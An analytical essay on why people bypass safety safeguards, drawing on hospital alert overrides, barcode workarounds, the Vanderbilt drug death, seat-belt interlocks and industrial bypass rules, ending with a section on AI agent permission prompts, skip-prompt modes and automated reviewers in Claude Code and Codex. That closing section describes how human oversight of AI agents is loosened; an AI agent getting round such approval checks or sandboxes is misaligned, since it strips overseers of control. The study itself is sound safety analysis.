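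A faulty protection is hardest to recognise when it fails to act. In November 2008, an A320 crew near Perpignan, France, were checking how their aircraft behaved at low speed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. This time the sensors had stuck at a low reading, so the stall protection did not activate as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

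## Software warnings clicked past in hospitals

Hospital staff override software warnings many times a day, usually with one click, and the software records each click. Researchers can therefore count overrides, which nobody has managed to do for German factory machines. It is much harder to tell from the records whether an override was a mistake.

### Three checks and three kinds of override

Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's record, including allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If it detects a problem, such as two drugs that interact badly, it displays an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and some systems prompt doctors to explain an override.

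In hospitals with barcode systems, the nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband at the bedside, and the software warns if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the order. An override in these systems means that the nurse records giving the medicine without a confirming scan. This can happen because the nurse dismissed a warning or because the barcode failed to scan.

The third check is a locked, computerised medicine cabinet, whose lock is an interlock like the gate switch on the press. Almost every American hospital uses these cabinets, according to Kelman's *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (2022). A nurse normally selects from the drugs ordered for a particular patient, after a pharmacist has checked the order. An override gives access to a much larger selection and skips the pharmacist's check. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients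 Safe*, from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, says staff should use an override only when even a short delay would put a patient at risk.

### How often doctors override alerts

Most of the research on prescribing concerns alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated that doctors override 90% of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the figure at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

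Hospitals use different software, set it to different levels of sensitivity and treat different patients, so the range of override rates matters more than the average. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of all kinds and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In one of the hospitals, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but only 57% on the general wards. Time pressure may explain the gap, but emergency doctors also treat different patients and prescribe different drugs.

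### Why a high override rate proves little

An override is appropriate if the doctor had a good clinical reason for it, for example that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. Researchers usually judge this by having pharmacists or doctors compare the patient's chart with written criteria. The share of alerts that doctors override does not predict the share of those overrides that are appropriate.

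The review by Poly and colleagues includes figures from intensive care units in 2016 and 2017 that show the difference. The last column gives the estimated number of alerts in every 1,000 that doctors wrongly overrode, calculated by multiplying the two rates.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 121 |
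| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 543 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 165 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 139 |
| Risky for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 20 |

Doctors overrode kidney alerts and dose alerts almost equally often, but their overrides of dose alerts were inappropriate about four times as often. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference. Looking only at the share of overrides that were inappropriate can also mislead. Most overrides of alerts for older patients were inappropriate, but doctors overrode so few of these alerts that the number of mistakes was small.

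The last column is a rough guide because the reviewers judged only selected overrides of each type, including about 40 for dose and 20 for older patients.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. Some of this variation reflects real differences in alerts and doctors, but researchers also used different criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right.

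The most common reason doctors give for overriding a warning is "will monitor". Monitoring is often a sensible response to a drug interaction, but "will monitor" is also the easiest option to click, and choosing it does not show whether anyone monitored the patient afterwards.

Even so, inappropriate overrides seem to matter. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm from drugs, but all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

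### Do the alerts protect patients?

If doctors override most alerts and are often right to do so, the alerts may not be preventing much harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, covering 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but the review found no significant reduction in harmful interactions. It estimated a 14% reduction in the odds of harm, with a margin of error from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. These results don't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but one would hope for clearer evidence of it after decades of use.

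In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, researchers in Australia compared hospitals that switched on interaction alerts with hospitals that left them off. Melissa Baysari, who led the work, told Australian Pharmacist in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the alerts "had no impact" on clinically relevant interactions or on harm.

Baysari's team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked. She also argued that adding alerts moves responsibility from the hospital to the clinician. Once a hospital has displayed a warning, it can blame the person who clicked past it, even if the warning was one of dozens that day.

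Inappropriate overrides are linked to harm, which seems to conflict with these findings. The link does not show that the overrides caused the harm, since doctors may make more questionable choices with very sick patients. Some alerts might also prevent harm if doctors noticed them among all the irrelevant ones.

### Cutting and ranking alerts

A Dutch trial tested the second possibility. Nine intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, which summarises the results, staff gave patients 12 to 14% fewer high-risk combinations. They also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

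This trial is the best evidence that showing fewer alerts can make the important ones work better. However, four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from gaining alerts rather than from losing irrelevant ones. The main result was also a count of risky drug combinations, which measures injuries only indirectly.

Another approach is to keep all the alerts but rank them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Its results differed enormously by level:

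| Level | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The ranking may not have caused the whole difference. The hospital assigned higher levels to more serious problems, which doctors might have taken more seriously anyway, and they presumably have little choice about a mandatory alert.

The figures also show that a hospital could easily lower its override rate without improving care. Across all three levels, doctors went ahead with 67% of the prescriptions that triggered an alert. If the hospital had abolished the reminders, that share would have dropped to 44% even if doctors had behaved exactly the same. The 517 prescriptions that the reminders stopped would have gone through, but doctors would have been interrupted over 50,000 fewer times. That would probably be an improvement, unless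 some of the 517 were dangerous.

Ranking has not worked consistently elsewhere. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, looked at ranking alerts by risk, providing shortcuts for common corrections, requiring reasons for overrides, and tailoring alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers. Only tailoring by role appeared to make prescribers accept more alerts. The 2024 review similarly found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals substantially cut the number of alerts. To know whether a change has helped, a hospital therefore has to count dangerous prescriptions or injuries as well as overrides.

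### Workarounds to barcode checks

A bedside barcode check can require a nurse to push a heavy cart into a small room and wake the patient, while a prescribing alert takes only a moment to dismiss. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff at five American hospitals worked around these barcode checks between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system and took part in one hospital's analysis of what could go wrong. They also examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

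Researchers identified 15 types of workaround used with barcode systems for giving medicines. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's barcode. In one, they did steps out of order, recording a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and the scanner itself, or wore them on their belts and sleeves. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in a dose. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

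The 31 causes included dead batteries, chewed wristbands and too few staff. Some barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan them. In other cases the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. Nurses could not have followed the procedure in these cases, so bypassing it was what Reason calls a necessary violation. Carrying a spare copy of a wristband is usually more for convenience, although letting a sick patient sleep is a better reason than saving time.

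Staff overrode the barcode check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. These are shares of all the times nurses gave medicines, including the great majority that triggered no warning, so they can't be compared directly with the 80 or 90% override rates for prescribing alerts. For more than three quarters of the medicine overrides, the only recorded reason was that a barcode would not scan, which leaves the underlying cause largely unclear.

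Override records also miss some of the most dangerous workarounds. When a nurse scans a copied wristband on a doorjamb, the system records a correct scan of the right patient, even if the nurse then gives the medicine to someone else. The press's control computer has the same weakness, because a spare part on the gate switch produces the same signal as a closed gate. A hospital that punished overrides might therefore record fewer of them while its nurses used more copied wristbands.

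The barcode system was still useful for catching errors, even though staff overrode its alerts far more often than they acted on them. In a later year, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which staff apparently changed the medicine or the patient instead of overriding. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with more than 31,000 medicine overrides in the month that Koppel and colleagues examined. The researchers did not measure how many errors the workarounds caused or whether any patients were harmed.

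Nurses still work around barcode systems. Researchers in Norway watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw them depart from the rules in more than half of their observations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021). Nurses in a more recent study, *I know I shouldn't but …*, left the computer in the corridor and memorised patients' details. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing barcodes, slow procedures and poor network connections among the obstacles, much as Koppel and colleagues had.

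### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan and felt claustrophobic. Her doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, mistakenly gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died early the next morning.

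The medical commentary site ZDoggMD published long excerpts from the federal inspection report, which gives the times from the cabinet's records. The order for Versed reached the system at 14:47 and a pharmacist approved it at 14:49. At 14:59 Vaught used the override and took out vecuronium, which nobody had ordered.

Vaught first typed "VE" into the cabinet's search and found no Versed, because she needed to search for its generic name, midazolam. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* explains that she then used the override and typed "VE" again. This time vecuronium came up, and she chose the first drug on the list.

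The override was probably unnecessary. A pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier, so a search for "midazolam" would presumably have found it. But the failed search made it look as if the cabinet was blocking a drug that the doctor had ordered, just as the locked valve at Formosa Plastics probably looked stuck to the operator. Vaught wanted only one sedative, but the override also gave her access to a drug that can kill a patient who is not on a ventilator.

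Several chances to catch the mistake remained. Vaught told inspectors that she was talking to a trainee while she searched. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name. After the injection she left Murphey without monitoring her. Radiology staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. One of them guessed that she had been alone for about 30 minutes when a porter found her unresponsive.

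Bedside barcode scanning is designed to catch this kind of mix-up, but the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied had places, including radiology, where staff could not always scan.

### How routine were overrides there?

Vaught told the state nursing board that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day". She said that an upgrade to the hospital's records system was delaying the cabinets and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get round this. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but another former Vanderbilt nurse, whom the prosecution called, testified that all the nurses were having delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to overcome them. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied this.

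Nobody has published how many overrides the nurses made each day. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, points out that the federal report does not discuss the figure. The cabinets recorded each transaction, so the hospital could presumably have counted the overrides. Vaught's decision to use the override was ordinary if nurses did so hundreds of times a day, but if they did so twice a week, needing it was a warning sign that she should have noticed.

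Frequent overriding is a known problem at other hospitals. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American group that studies drug errors, has found that staff too often treat cabinet overrides as routine. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, lists queues, late prescriptions and confusion about the rules among the reasons. Cabinets accounted for more than 75% of the override events reported to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, and just over a quarter of the events involved a drug with a high risk of serious harm. Like accident reports, these reports don't show how risky a typical override is.

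### The dispute over criminal blame

Prosecutors called the override reckless and based a charge of reckless homicide partly on it. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Patient Safety Solutions reports.

Evidence that overrides were routine weakens the argument that her override was reckless, but it does not excuse her later omissions. A University of Florida review of the case (2022) lists the override alongside her failures to confirm the drug at the cabinet, confirm it again at the bedside and stay with the patient. Slow cabinets did not prevent her from reading the label. The prosecution had a stronger case on these failures than on the override.

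Critics of the verdict argue that the jury did not hear enough about the hospital's part in the death. ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict* objects that staff could reach a paralysing drug by typing two letters and using an override, and that they could not search by brand and generic names at the same time. ISMP wants cabinets to require the first five letters of a drug's name. Vaught would then have had to type "VERSE", which does not match vecuronium.

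A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital was not punished. It did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The University of Florida blames the wrong cause of death on Vaught's failure to record the drug in Murphey's notes. That explanation is too generous to the hospital, because Vaught told a doctor and a nurse practitioner about the mistake after a colleague spotted it. She also told inspectors that a manager had said the new system would record the drug automatically.

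Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. AORN's *Will the Vaught Verdict Make Surgery Less Safe?* (2022) describes fears that nurses will stop reporting their own mistakes if they might be prosecuted. The fear is reasonable, since Vaught's admission did not protect her, but it is a prediction made soon after the verdict, not evidence that reporting fell.

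## How bypasses are limited and controlled

ISMP proposes making nurses type five letters of a drug's name, which would make one dangerous mix-up harder but would not change their reasons for using the cabinet's override. Other remedies remove the reason for a bypass or control the bypasses an organisation allows. How much any of them helps depends on the risk a bypass adds, and that risk depends more on when people bypass a safeguard than on how long the bypass lasts.

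### Why timing matters more than duration

A demand is an occasion when a dangerous state requires a safeguard to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safeguard doesn't. Suppose a pressure trip has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 when it is switched on, and operators bypass it 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If demands are equally likely at any moment, 2% of them will arrive during a bypass. The trip will also fail on 1% of the rest, so its overall probability of failure on demand is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, or about 0.03.

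Now suppose the operators bypass the trip for the same total of one week, but during start-ups and while dealing with faults, and a fifth of all demands occur during those bypasses. The trip will then fail on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208 of demands, or about 0.21. The table shows the effect at a plant where the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years.

| Use of the bypass | Share of demands on which the trip fails | Average time between failures |
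|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| 2% of the time, at random | 0.03 | 336 years |
| 2% of the time, covering a fifth of demands | 0.21 | 48 years |

The second calculation matters more because people seldom bypass safeguards at random times. The Bayer operators bypassed their interlock during start-up, and the Tangmere crew opened the isolating cock just before a red signal. One fifth is only an illustration. To work out its own figure, a plant would have to record when the demands came as well as the hours in bypass.

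The calculation also affects which remedy is worth paying for. Halving the share of demands that arrive during a bypass would lower the last figure from 0.208 to 0.109, while making the trip twice as reliable would lower it only to 0.204.

### Removing the reason

In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Elliott quotes the main clauses of IEC 61511 on bypasses. Under one clause, designers must minimise the need to bypass a safety system "while hazards are present". Bypasses made under those conditions are the kind that produce the 0.21. At Bayer, a heater that could reach 135 °C would have reduced the need for a bypass.

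ISO 14119 prescribes a four-step process for machine guards, as described in *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page by the interlock manufacturer Fortress Safety. The designer first selects and installs the interlock properly, then checks whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove that reason, and makes the interlock harder to defeat only if that fails.

*Defeating of safeguards*, an article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, quotes the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which requires guards that are not easy to bypass. The guards must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and, where possible, allow maintenance without being removed or disabled. A manufacturer who learns that customers regularly bypass a guard has to find out why.

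IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers (DGUV), has developed a web application for the second of the ISO steps. The application, *MaSeM*, scores the incentive to defeat a machine's safeguards. For each task, the user answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the task is possible without defeating the safeguard, and rates the advantages of working without the safeguard. DGUV explains that a single "no" suggests an unsafe machine, however small the advantages. ISO 14119 includes the same method.

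A toolsetter cannot free a jammed sheet on a power press with the gate closed. Unless the press has a special mode for this task, the toolsetter has to bypass the gate's interlock, so the design needs to change. An operator can feed in sheets with the gate working, but leaving it open would save three seconds per piece. That saving is also an incentive to bypass the interlock, and replacing the gate with a light curtain might remove it. DGUV wants people who know how to operate the machine to score these incentives, which they can do before it leaves the factory and anyone has formed a habit of bypassing.

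*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a more detailed version of a tool for assessing incentives to bypass safeguards, with 72 possible incentives and four levels of probability. Safety staff at four companies tried it. On one press, the same interlocked gate scored "high" for fault-finding and "moderate" for normal operation, so the tool can show which task needs attention. But only two of the 46 combinations of task and safeguard scored "low", so the tool gives a company little help in deciding what it can leave alone.

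The companies gave their opinion of the tool, which is weaker evidence than a count of bypasses before and after a redesign. Certifico's *EN ISO 12100* reproduces an IFA text claiming that bypassing can be avoided completely only on a machine where it brings no advantage, which goes further than the evidence. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* names a poor safety concept as the most common reason for bypassing, and the German surveys also found less bypassing of light curtains than of movable guards. Both findings fit the theory, but neither tests it. The best trial of removing a nuisance comes from the Dutch intensive care units that stopped showing low-risk drug alerts, but for machine guards the case rests mostly on expert opinion.

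### Making a bypass harder

Designers who cannot remove the incentive to bypass an interlock can put its switch out of reach, hide it or fix it so that nobody can unscrew it. A magnet or a piece of metal can trigger some uncoded switches, and Fortress Safety explains that ISO allows uncoded non-contact switches only where nobody is likely to defeat them. An individually coded switch responds only to its matching part, so a spare part from the storeroom will not operate it.

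The control system can also check for signs of a bypass, such as the constant signal from a spare part on the gate switch. The operator has to open the gate to load each piece, so if the press makes 400 strokes and the gate signal never changes, the control system can stop the press and call a supervisor. IBF Solutions recommends checking signals against the normal sequence of work in this way.

Obstacles probably prevent many casual bypasses, but they don't remove the incentive to bypass. Someone who can no longer defeat the gate switch may wire around the relay instead, which would also disable the light curtain. American drivers in the 1970s showed on a large scale how people respond to a strict interlock they dislike.

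### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

From January 1972, most new American cars had a buzzer and a light to remind people to wear their seat belts. Drivers got around both by fastening the belt behind their backs or knotting it so that it stayed pulled out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore required an ignition interlock on 1974 model-year cars. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or latched the belt, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

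Researchers observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities:

| Model year and equipment | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973, buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

NHTSA's own study in 19 cities found that 67% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts. People who buy new cars may differ from other drivers, but that could hardly explain why belt use doubled within one model year. The interlock clearly worked at first. However, between 33% and 41% of the drivers in these cars were not wearing a belt, so they must have bypassed the interlock or taken the belt off after starting the engine.

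Belt use then fell as more drivers disconnected the system. In some cars they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The interlock also triggered falsely, because the passenger seat sensor could register a bag of groceries as an unbelted person. Even when it worked properly, drivers had to fasten the belt just to start the car and let it idle or move it a few metres. Marist Poll notes that many drivers felt controlled, at a time when only 11 to 14% of Americans wore belts.

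In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring seat-belt interlocks or continuous buzzers and allowed drivers and dealers to remove the interlocks already in cars. NHTSA replaced them with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. The new reminder was easy to tolerate but had almost no effect on belt use. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

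NHTSA had introduced the interlock without adequate trials. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study that NHTSA had funded, and it used rental cars. Belt use was 56% with the interlock and about 50% with buzzers, so the interlock seemed to add little. These results were a poor guide to privately owned cars, because people rarely tamper with a rental car, and buzzers later proved almost useless in cars that drivers owned. A third of the drivers in the study said they would disconnect the system in their own car, which better predicted what happened.

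A hard limit can do a lot of good even if many people bypass it. But it can also cause so much resentment that users, or the politicians they elect, get rid of it altogether. Workers lack the power to repeal a requirement for machine guards, but they can still bypass the guards, and their managers may tolerate it.

Other measures lasted longer. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to measures that forced them to buckle up, by two to one. Air bags, which work without any action by the driver, eventually became standard. State laws and police enforcement did much to raise belt use to about 75% nationally by the early 2000s. It was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the others. Other differences between the states may explain some of that gap, but belt use also rose after well-publicised enforcement campaigns. According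 to The Day, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since found that interlocks can increase belt use, so their hurried introduction may have been more at fault than the idea.

### Controlling the bypasses that remain

Some bypasses are unavoidable, because engineers have to test and repair safeguards while a plant is running. The rules for process plants and American reactors treat these bypasses as temporary changes that need their own protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the reactor rules in *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), which its staff use to review designs.

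| | Process plants (IEC 61511) | American reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a bypass | People with a key or password, under management controls | Qualified staff, with the control room operator's permission |
| Substitute protection | Compensating measures that a hazard analysis has found adequate | Actions required by the plant's technical specifications |
| Time limit | A stated maximum | Set in the technical specifications |
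| How it ends | Operators follow a procedure, and a timer is optional | Automatically, for operational bypasses |
| Display | Safety-critical status, which may include bypasses | Bypass indicators in the control room |

**Separate authorisation** means that someone other than the person who wants the bypass must approve it. The approver has less to gain from saving time and may know about other work under way. Ed Marszal runs the consultancy and software company Kenexis and has long served on the American committee for process safety standards. On a Kenexis podcast, he recommends getting approval from instrument engineers, operations and management. Emergencies need a faster route, such as the rules that let pilots and reactor operators depart from normal requirements.

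The evidence for requiring authorisation consists of expert opinion and individual accidents. The Illiopolis accident supports it, but the Delaware City accident counts against it, because a second key holder did not prevent the mistake there. Comparing bypass accidents at plants with strict and lax authorisation would provide more convincing evidence.

Compensating measures can be instruments or people. Kenexis advises plants to look first for another working device that does the same job as the bypassed one. If there is none, a person has to take over, with written instructions on which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. The plant must also check that the person would have enough time to act.

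The benefit depends heavily on how reliable the substitute is. If a watchkeeper catches nine out of ten demands during a bypass, the trip and the watchkeeper together fail on 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.028 of demands, compared with 0.208 without a watchkeeper. If the watchkeeper catches only half, the figure is 0.108. Operators are busiest during start-ups and faults, so the lower catch rate may be more realistic. The officer on the Deepwater Horizon had clear instructions for the general alarm but did not sound it in time.

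**Time limits** on bypasses are based on risk calculations. IEC 61511 requires a plant to define the longest time that a safety system may stay in bypass for repair or testing. Marszal explains that engineers assume a repair time when they calculate a system's probability of failure on demand, so a bypass that lasts longer than the assumed time would make the calculation wrong.

The usual assumption is 72 hours. According to Marszal, this allows a device that fails at 17:30 on a Friday to wait for the day shift on Monday, and has nothing to do with how dangerous the process is. Seventy-two hours is 0.8% of a year, so one such repair a year would raise the pressure trip's probability of failing on demand from 0.01 to about 0.018. This calculation assumes that demands are no more likely during the repair than at other times, which may be reasonable for a failed sensor but not for a bypass at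 start-up.

A better method is to shorten the time limit as more protection is lost. An old operating table for an American reactor, published by the NRC, allowed the plant to run for up to seven days with one channel of its flood protection out of action, but only 24 hours with two. IEC 61511 suggests in a note that plants could also limit how many bypasses are active at once, but it requires neither this limit nor a timer to enforce the maximum bypass time.

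### Automatic return and visible status

Nuclear rules rely less on people remembering to remove bypasses. U.S. rules require operational bypasses to be removed automatically, as the IAEA also recommends, and the NRC interprets this to mean that the operator "shall have no role" in removing them.

The NRC's *Appendix 7-A Branch Technical Positions (ICSB)* (1981) covers tanks that inject water into the reactor if the cooling circuit breaks. It counts a closed valve on such a tank as a bypass, so the valve should open automatically when the circuit's pressure rises above a set value or when the signal for emergency water is triggered. That signal should also cancel any bypass that is holding the valve closed. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the emergency cooling stayed blocked until the accident.

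The NRC's staff took the same approach to trips with two settings. If a planned way of running the reactor needs a stricter setting, the change should be automatic, because a circuit is more reliable than an operator. A plant that cannot do this has to shut down before changing the setting by hand. The drum-level trip at Chernobyl depended on someone remembering to turn a key, which such a rule would have prevented.

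The NRC gives the greater reliability of circuits as a reason for removing bypasses automatically, but cites no measurements. The research on forgetting that the NTSB summarised after the Togiak crash supports this reasoning. However, a safeguard that returns at the wrong moment can shut a plant down unnecessarily. Elliott promotes software that prevents a bypass from being removed while the measured value is beyond the trip limit. That is sensible if the sensor is faulty, but if the reading is correct, the software keeps the protection off when the plant needs it. Someone would have to check the reading against another instrument first.

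**Making a bypass visible** lets other people take precautions. Under the NRC's 1981 positions, indicators should show operators the state of each safety system and whether the reactor may keep running. If two reactors share a system, both control rooms should show the bypass. These indicators are more useful than the white lamp in Hageland's planes, which showed only that the terrain alerts were off.

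Elliott's software also reminds operators of active bypasses at shift changes. This could help with poor handovers like the one at Bayer, but the claim comes from a company that sells the software. Bypass displays have long had official support, and the NRC revised its guide to them in 2010 (*Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide*, 2010). The NRC staff's later *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no problems with the guide. The regulator therefore still considered it acceptable, but the review doesn't show that the guidance had prevented accidents.

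### What a log is for

A log should record who bypassed what, when, why and for how long. Without one, other checks lose much of their value, as the broken seals at Wootton Bassett did. Marszal recommends tracking bypasses in the software that plants use to approve other changes. The software can then flag any bypass still open and e-mail the people responsible when one overruns. He sells such software, but a plant could do much the same with a spreadsheet and a conscientious supervisor.

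Somebody also has to read the log, and West Coast Railways did not routinely review its recorder data. Regulators can neglect such reviews too. After Chernobyl, the NRC's staff thought procedure violations at American reactors were infrequent and rarely deliberate, but admitted that their nature and extent were "basically unknown". The NRC's *Task CH1* describes a plan to search incident reports for violations and work out how often they happened. In 2011 the NRC said its programme for general safety issues would not pursue the matter further because it did not count as a safety issue under the programme's rules.

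### Can permission make bypassing routine?

Critics of paper authorisation can argue that it makes bypassing easier to accept. A worker may feel uneasy about breaking a rule, but a signed form makes the same act look safe. If an approver signs ten forms a day and never refuses one, the signature adds little protection. Three signatures may be no better than one if each person assumes the other two have checked.

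INSAG's criticism of the easy, permitted bypasses at Chernobyl and the passwords that supervisors left logged in at Bayer both support this objection, but they do not show how often authorisation weakens in this way. Elliott makes a related complaint about traditional key switches, which anyone can turn and which leave no record.

Banning all bypasses would probably be worse than permitting some. People would still need them to test sensors and start up plants, and they would have more reason to hide what they did, like the nurses who scanned copied wristbands. When a bypass is permitted, the next shift at least has a chance of knowing about it.

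A plant can check whether its bypass approvals have become a formality by counting how many requests approvers refuse, how many bypasses they extend past the original limit, and how often the same safeguard appears in the log. Repeated bypasses of one safeguard are more informative than a low refusal rate, since staff may ask only when they have a good reason. If supervisors have approved the same bypass at 40 of the last 50 start-ups, the trip does not suit start-up. Engineers should redesign it or provide a planned bypass that covers only start-up conditions and ends automatically.

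## What the evidence implies for configurable AI safety settings

With software, approval can become a formality within a day. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Before some of these steps, it asks a person for approval with a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

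### Settings and who can change them

A configurable AI safety setting is a control that somebody can tighten, loosen or switch off after the developer has released the AI system. Examples include permission prompts, content filters that block certain requests or answers, and limits on use that keep a system away from certain purposes, files or networks. Up to four parties can change such settings. The table, based mainly on Anthropic's documentation, shows what each can do with Claude Code.

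| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| User | Answer prompts before most actions that could do damage, let an automated check decide instead, or skip nearly all prompts |
| Administrator | Forbid the automated check, or forbid skipping prompts, for the whole organisation |
| Customer organisation | Decide what the administrator enforces and which contract terms to accept |
| Developer | Choose the starting mode, fix some limits that nobody else can change, and switch off the automated check remotely |

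Skipping the prompts is a bypass even though Anthropic provides a mode for it, because a bypass can be permitted. Approving a prompt is not a bypass, since the prompt is there to be answered. Someone who approves prompts without reading them leaves the safeguard on but gets little protection from it.

A few protections still apply in the mode that skips prompts. Claude Code blocks commands that a user or administrator has forbidden, whatever the mode. It also asks before deleting, for example, the user's entire home directory, although a recent version lets users turn off that prompt too.

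Organisations can set stricter limits than their staff would choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration that requires the company's programming agent, Codex, to stay inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach.

### The argument from industry to AI

The civilian cases suggest an argument with four premises:

1. People bypass safeguards that slow their work and are mostly wrong.
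2. AI safety settings often slow work and are mostly wrong.
3. These settings are easy to change.
4. An organisation in a hurry will permit the change.

The conclusion is that people will relax many of these settings, and will do so most when the pressure is highest.

The first premise has good support. Pilots in Alaska silenced terrain alerts that sounded during legal flight, and German safety specialists estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on more than a quarter of machines. The same estimate implies that most machines had all their safeguards working, so the premise describes a tendency.

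The last part of the conclusion needs separate evidence, because people also turn off annoying alarms when there is no crisis. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon inhibited alarms for about a year so that people could sleep. Similarly, a programmer who switches off prompts when work is quiet may still have them off when an emergency comes. The setting would then be relaxed during the emergency, but not because of it.

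Almost all the public data are about permission prompts in programming agents. They are less informative about content filters, because the person a filter blocks often cannot change it.

### Are the prompts mostly needless?

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user with a prompt, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven instead. If its decisions were correct, about one prompt in 100 would have concerned an action worth stopping.

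That makes the prompts much more accurate than the gas detector in the Deepwater Horizon example, which gave one real alarm in 526, but the prompts come far more often. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one programmer complained to them of a prompt "every 10 seconds".

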